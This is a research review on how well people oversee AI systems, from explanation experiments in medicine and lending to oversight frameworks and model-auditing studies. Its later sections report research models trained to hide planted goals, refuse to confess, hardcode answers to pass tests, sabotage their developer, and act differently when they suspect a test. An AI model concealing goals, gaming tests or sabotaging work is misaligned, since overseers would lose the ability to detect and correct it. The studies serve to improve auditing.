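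Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't show this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning steps accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the brief version accepted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether its few words of explanation were correct. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points in either direction.

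Much of the gain may have come from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on these cases from 75% to 80%. If radiologists accept about 90% of correct diagnoses, this improvement alone could account for up to 4.5 (0.9 × 5) of the 7.2 points. In one analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy, the step-by-step version still came out ahead. Another analysis, which kept only the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, found no significant advantage.

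The list of five diagnoses did much worse. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list accepted that suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options may seem complete and discourage people from thinking of others. If so, more explanation can weaken oversight even when it follows normal medical practice.

Citations also seem like a good way to make answers checkable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110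 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one seemed to. Checking the sources therefore seems to have worked well only when they plainly failed to support CORA's answer.

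The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its source more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations increased or reduced overreliance. In ordinary use, nobody asks physicians to rate every source, and many may not read the sources at all.

The layout of written reasoning also affects how well people catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in reasoning by GPT-5 and showed it to 50 people in six formats. In the most popular format, which gave a plan before carrying it out, participants found the faulty step in 57.1% of the flawed examples and wrongly saw errors in 19.2% of the sound ones. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they found the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed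 examples and wrongly saw errors in 7.7% of the sound ones.

Each format received only about 50 judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The planted errors were also the kind that reading can reveal, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. If a model followed a hint but left it out of its reasoning, every written step might look correct, and careful reading would not expose the problem.

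### Would more faithful explanations have helped?

Defenders of explanations could reply that most of these experiments used explanations that may not have been faithful. A heatmap that doesn't show what a network computed is unlikely to help a doctor catch the network's errors.

The apartment experiment is the best evidence that faithfulness is not enough, because participants saw the exact formula and still caught fewer large errors. The maze results suggest that faithfulness isn't necessary either. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the highlighted path did not describe any model's computation, but it still helped people reject wrong answers. Müller's review also offers some support, since the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. This result is hard to interpret, though, because nobody has shown that some of those methods are much more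 faithful than others on the images in question.

An earlier experiment varied faithfulness more directly. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), 327 people saw software that detected offensive tweets, with different combinations of accurate or inaccurate classifiers and high- or low-fidelity explanations. Trust depended on both the classifier's accuracy and the explanation. The experiment measured how much people trusted the classifier, not how many of its errors they caught.

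Fok and Weld are probably right that, for single decisions, being able to check an answer matters more than faithfulness. But faithfulness still matters for finding the rule behind many decisions, as the postcode bank's false income explanation shows. An officer who sees a refusal for someone earning 60,000, well above the stated limit of 40,000, may overrule it, so the false explanation has helped her catch a bad decision. However, she will probably conclude that the model misread the income and report a data error, and the bank will go on refusing people from the South. A faithful explanation would have revealed the rule behind all 40 refusals of well-paid southerners.

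Faithfulness should therefore matter most when people look for a fault that affects many cases. Hardly any of the experiments above tested this, because they scored each decision separately and did not ask participants to diagnose the model's fault. The experiment with biased models came closest, and its heatmaps helped little. That may be because the clinicians saw only a few cases each, or because a heatmap can highlight a bone without showing that the model is estimating the patient's age.

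### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether faithfulness matters, researchers would have to vary it separately from plausibility. They could build a model with a known fault and show each group of participants its advice with one of four kinds of explanation: faithful and plausible, faithful but implausible, unfaithful but plausible, or neither. Another group would see the advice alone, and a sixth would see it with a confidence estimate. Participants should work in the relevant profession, because the public can't tell whether an unusual reason for a diagnosis is absurd.

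An insulin-dosing study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used part of this design. In ten cases, its researchers shuffled the feature scores onto the wrong features without telling the doctors. But experts had checked that the shuffled explanations did not match any plausible clinical situation. The false explanations were therefore less convincing as well as less faithful, and either flaw could have caused any difference in the doctors' decisions.

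Researchers also need a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to slightly different questions. The questions would have to include cases where the usual correlations don't hold, or the bank's income explanation would pass the test.

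The experiment would have to be large because researchers can measure overreliance only when the model's advice is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, they need about 385 judgements of wrong advice in each group. If the model is right 80% of the time, each group needs about 1,925 cases, or 96 people judging 20 cases each. In practice, researchers would need more people, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Even without that increase, six groups would require nearly 600 professionals, more than took part in any of the medical experiments described here.

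After the last case, the researchers should ask participants whether the model has a systematic fault, what it is, and which future cases it will affect. Some participants should see a model without the planted fault, so the researchers can measure how often people report one that isn't there. If faithful explanations improved these answers but not decisions on individual cases, a bank would have good reason to give the explanations to the staff who audit its model, but much less reason to show them to every loan officer.

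## When inspection gives people control

A loan officer may know that the bank's model refuses applicants because of their postcode but still have to send out the refusals if her manager doesn't let her overrule the model. A better explanation would not help her. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to work out what else an overseer needs.

### Power, knowledge, attention and motive

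Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only under four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that managers always ignore.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
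- **Self-control.** The person can decide what to do and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars in which nothing ever happens may be unable to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to overrule the system to make it less fair.

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Explanation methods contribute to only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, whereas training the overseer can help with all four. A weakness in one condition limits the value of the others. Suppose radiologists notice 60% of a tool's errors but have time to correct only half of those, so they correct 30%. If explanations helped them notice 80%, they would correct 40%. If they still noticed 60% but extra staff gave them time to correct 90% of those, they would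 correct 54%.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018, in an account of "meaningful human control" that drew on debates about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The test has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Tracing means that at least one of those people understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

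The postcode bank fails the tracking condition because it wants to lend to people who can afford to repay, but its model would refuse a southerner on any income. It may also fail the tracing condition, because the officers who sign the refusals don't know that the model uses postcodes, and the engineers who do know may think the officers are responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can be under human control without anyone watching each decision. An emergency brake could meet their standard even if it acts faster than any driver, provided that it responds to the right things and its designers take responsibility for it. Sterz and colleagues ask instead whether a particular overseer can oversee the system effectively.

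The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, is more practical. Its criteria for monitoring are whether the relevant information is available and whether overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Its criteria for intervention are whether overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether any action is feasible in the time available. It also divides oversight among people who correct single outputs, people who follow the system over many cases and can have it retrained, and people who enforce the rules. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they noticed that its two official overseers might each leave the problem to the other.

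All three accounts require people who understand the system well enough and can affect what it does, though different tasks may need different people. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, a bank that gives its officers no time or authority has no grounds to blame them when the model goes wrong.

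### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Organisations often blame such people. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a crash as the front of a car absorbs the impact.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that laws requiring human oversight encourage this. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms and found two flaws. Research suggests that people cannot do what the policies require of them. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable, since an agency can reply that a person checks the results. Vendors and agencies then escape accountability, and the blame shifts to front-line staff.

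He proposes making institutions responsible in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For example, a welfare office might rely on its caseworkers to catch false accusations of fraud. If a trial showed that they accepted 17 of every 20 false accusations, the office could not count the caseworkers as a safeguard.

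Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems in some settings, and practising on deliberately faulty outputs can make people better at catching them. The design of the system can also help. In one method, a model produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this is more accurate than letting people choose from all possible answers.

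These examples are evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't address the criticism that oversight rules make bad algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can copy the four conditions into its manual without meeting them, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough. Gaube and colleagues largely accept Green's second criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, and want organisations to measure whether their oversight works.

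Green's demand for evidence is the best protection against this, and the other accounts don't conflict with it. But his remedy covers governments, so a private lender could ignore it. Approval before adoption is also little evidence of what will happen later, when a hospital replaces its scanners or an office doubles each caseworker's files. The institution would have to repeat the trial whenever conditions changed.

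### Why Claude answered in Russian

A model's developer can meet the conditions more easily than a caseworker can. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Anyone reading the conversations could see the problem without special tools, but the researchers did not know how to interpret it.

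Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, to investigate why a model replied in Russian in one conversation. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to have been the cue, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

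They then checked five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In every one, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Such descriptions often contain invented details, but if the mentions of Russian had been random inventions, other languages should have turned up as well.

The pattern suggested a fault in the training data, possibly that someone had translated prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer a user's "real" language from slight hints and reply in it. The researchers searched the data and found examples that matched. They then had epistemic access in the full sense, since they knew of a fault, a likely cause and an action that might remove it.

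Anthropic also met the other conditions. It had causal power because it controlled the data and the training. Its researchers had time to investigate because the model was not yet on sale. The company had good reason to want English prompts to get English answers. A fault that customers liked, such as flattery, would be a harder test of its intentions.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report a repair. Anthropic describes the faulty data as the cause, but the published evidence is only that the researchers predicted a kind of data and then found it. To confirm the cause, they would have to train one copy of the model with the faulty data and one without, and compare how often each switched languages. It is also unclear how much the descriptions were needed. A simple search for English prompts with foreign answers might have found the same data, though the researchers would have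 had to think of running it.

The team used the same approach when Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own written calculations came to 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers, and the descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

### Audits of models with planted faults

A Russian answer to an English question was obviously odd, but a hidden goal may leave no such sign. Researchers therefore test auditors on models in which they have planted a hidden goal.

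Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented biases in reward models, the software that scores answers during training. One supposed bias was a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It went on to exploit the other five without training. Four teams tried to find out what was behind its behaviour:

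| Teams | Access | Found the hidden goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The model, its training data and internal features from a sparse autoencoder | Yes, both |
| One | The model and its training data, but no internal features | Yes |
| One | Ordinary chat only | No |

The team without internal features succeeded partly by writing the opening words of the model's reply in the style of a private note about what not to mention. Reading the network's activations was therefore helpful but not essential. There were only four teams, so differences in skill could also explain some of the results.

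Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13% of single runs. Runs often failed because the agent stuck to an early guess. When another program pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

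Searching the training data exposes a model's hidden motive only if the data contains evidence of it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues withheld the data from their auditing agents. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder still identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's descriptions can reveal things auditors would otherwise miss. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and this appeared in the descriptions as a known bias of reward models.

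One reason for caution is that the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have contained information about the invented biases from the start. Its success also depended on which layer it read. A version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they found the answer quickly and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

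A low success rate is less of a problem if auditors can run an agent many times. With a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs would include at least one correct report about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But in a real audit nobody knows the right answer, so auditors would have to test the claims in the ten reports to work out which to believe.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, across 56 versions of an open model, and trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

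With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. A second AI wrote many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This tool used no information from inside the network. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat on the easier models, but on those with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

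Sometimes the internal evidence was right but the agent failed to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the programming-contest format, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Other tools gave the agent false leads. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

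AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published three months later. The benchmark's planted faults may also differ from those that arise by accident. Still, its results suggest that access to a network's activations does not automatically make an audit better. Investigators also have to know how to use what they find.

A person's judgement can improve on an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which studied the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

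The agent had seen the evidence against the other two. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the signs disappeared when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of them odd for other reasons. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In one, a model refused an employee's unauthorised request, but wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the audit does not show that a person would catch a more careful one.

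### When a model recognises the test

Every audit of a model's behaviour depends on the model acting as it would in real use. This was in doubt for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that the model recognised a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

The higher figure gave the company a reason not to treat the 0% as proof of good behaviour, although it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with customers. In response, a developer can make the tests more realistic, give their results less weight or delay a release.

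Anthropic later measured test awareness in Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested in 16% of conversations that the model suspected a test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations with users. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signs of test awareness, the figures rose or fell as expected.

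An overseer who relies on the descriptions alone can underestimate how often a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from replies that were thousands of tokens long, and often missed the passage where the model mentioned a test.

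### Deciding in minutes

The auditor of the five models had an average of 24 minutes for each, with most of the preparation already done. A loan officer with forty seconds per file can't see the training data, rerun the model or retrain it. A natural language autoencoder would be no use to her. It generates about 500 tokens for each set of activations, so applying it to every token of a long conversation is impractical even for experts.

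Speaking about the systems that ban Gmail accounts, Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Staff in many clinics and benefit offices are also short of time. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can remove both knowledge and power. A person with a few seconds may not understand a warning, and even someone who does can't act on it if the option to overrule the system has already disappeared.

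Workplace rules can discourage people from acting even when they have time. If an officer has to write a report each time she overrules the model but not when she agrees with it, agreeing is easier. A bank could reduce this effect by also asking for her reasons in a random sample of cases where she agreed. A recruiter who must both prevent unfairness and hire the highest-scoring candidates has conflicting duties, and Sterz and colleagues warn that this may give the recruiter the wrong intentions for oversight. They also discuss letting people reach their own view before they see the system's. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds that designers can't stop people from having bad intentions, but can make the job satisfying enough that good ones are more likely.

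People with little time are most useful for oversight when they can check a fact quickly and report what they find. If 20 bank officers each overrule the model's refusals of two well-paid southerners, no officer has enough cases to notice a pattern, but an analyst who collects all 40 does. The bank then needs someone with the authority to withdraw the model. Gaube and colleagues likewise recommend that front-line overseers report problems to people who can change the system.

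### Supervising software agents

AI agents that write and run software create more work to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents, most of them daily. The developers set limits before an agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result.

Research on explanations is mostly about reviewing results, but limits set in advance may give people more control. An agent without permission to delete a company's database can't delete it, whatever its reasons for trying. The developer can set that limit without understanding the agent, but needs to know which actions would do serious harm. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time monitoring may be impossible when many agents work together, and that such systems may need guardrails before anyone uses them.

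Reviewing was difficult. If an agent proposes 60 changes a day and carefully reviewing each one takes 15 minutes, one person would need 15 hours to check them all. The developers looked for shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

That shortcut is reasonable when the tests are good and the agent is trying to solve the problem. It fails with a model like the one in AuditBench that wrote the expected answers into its code, because such code is designed to pass the tests. Developers who rely on the shortcut could protect themselves by hiding some tests from the agent.

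The interviews show what developers do but don't measure how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all had passed a screening for experience with agents. People with less experience would probably find the work harder.

Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma, because people who let AI do a task get less practice at it and less feedback on their own judgement. They cite a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

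An explanation can't easily make up for such a loss, because a doctor needs her own knowledge to recognise that a plausible reason is wrong. Programmers could suffer the same loss. Thirteen of the 17 developers had at least seven years of experience, so most had learned to program before agents could do it for them. It is still unknown whether people who learn alongside agents will be able to review the agents' code. An employer could find out by regularly giving staff some cases without AI and others with planted errors.

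What an overseer should inspect therefore depends on the task, and every kind of inspection needs a separate check:

| Oversight task | Inspection that supports it | Check that the inspection needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catch one wrong output | Original records, a confidence estimate, or an explanation the person can verify | Compare how many wrong outputs people accept with and without it |
| Find a systematic fault | Results by group, collected overrides, or a readable model | Rerun the model on cases that break the usual correlations |
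| Find a hidden goal | Varied prompts, written reasoning and readings of activations | Blind audits that include harmless models, to count false alarms |
| Judge whether a safety test is realistic | Internal signs that the model recognises a test | Rewrite the test, and alter unrelated activations for comparison |
| Repair a fault | Search of the training data, guided by behaviour or activations | Retrain without the suspected cause and see whether the fault goes |
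| Contest a decision | The stated reasons and the data the model used | An independent rerun with the disputed item changed |
| Assign responsibility | Records of what the overseer saw, knew and could do | Test whether someone in the same position could have prevented the harm |
| Stop a system | Error rates over time and the number of people affected | Practise the shutdown, and compare the harm of stopping with that of continuing |
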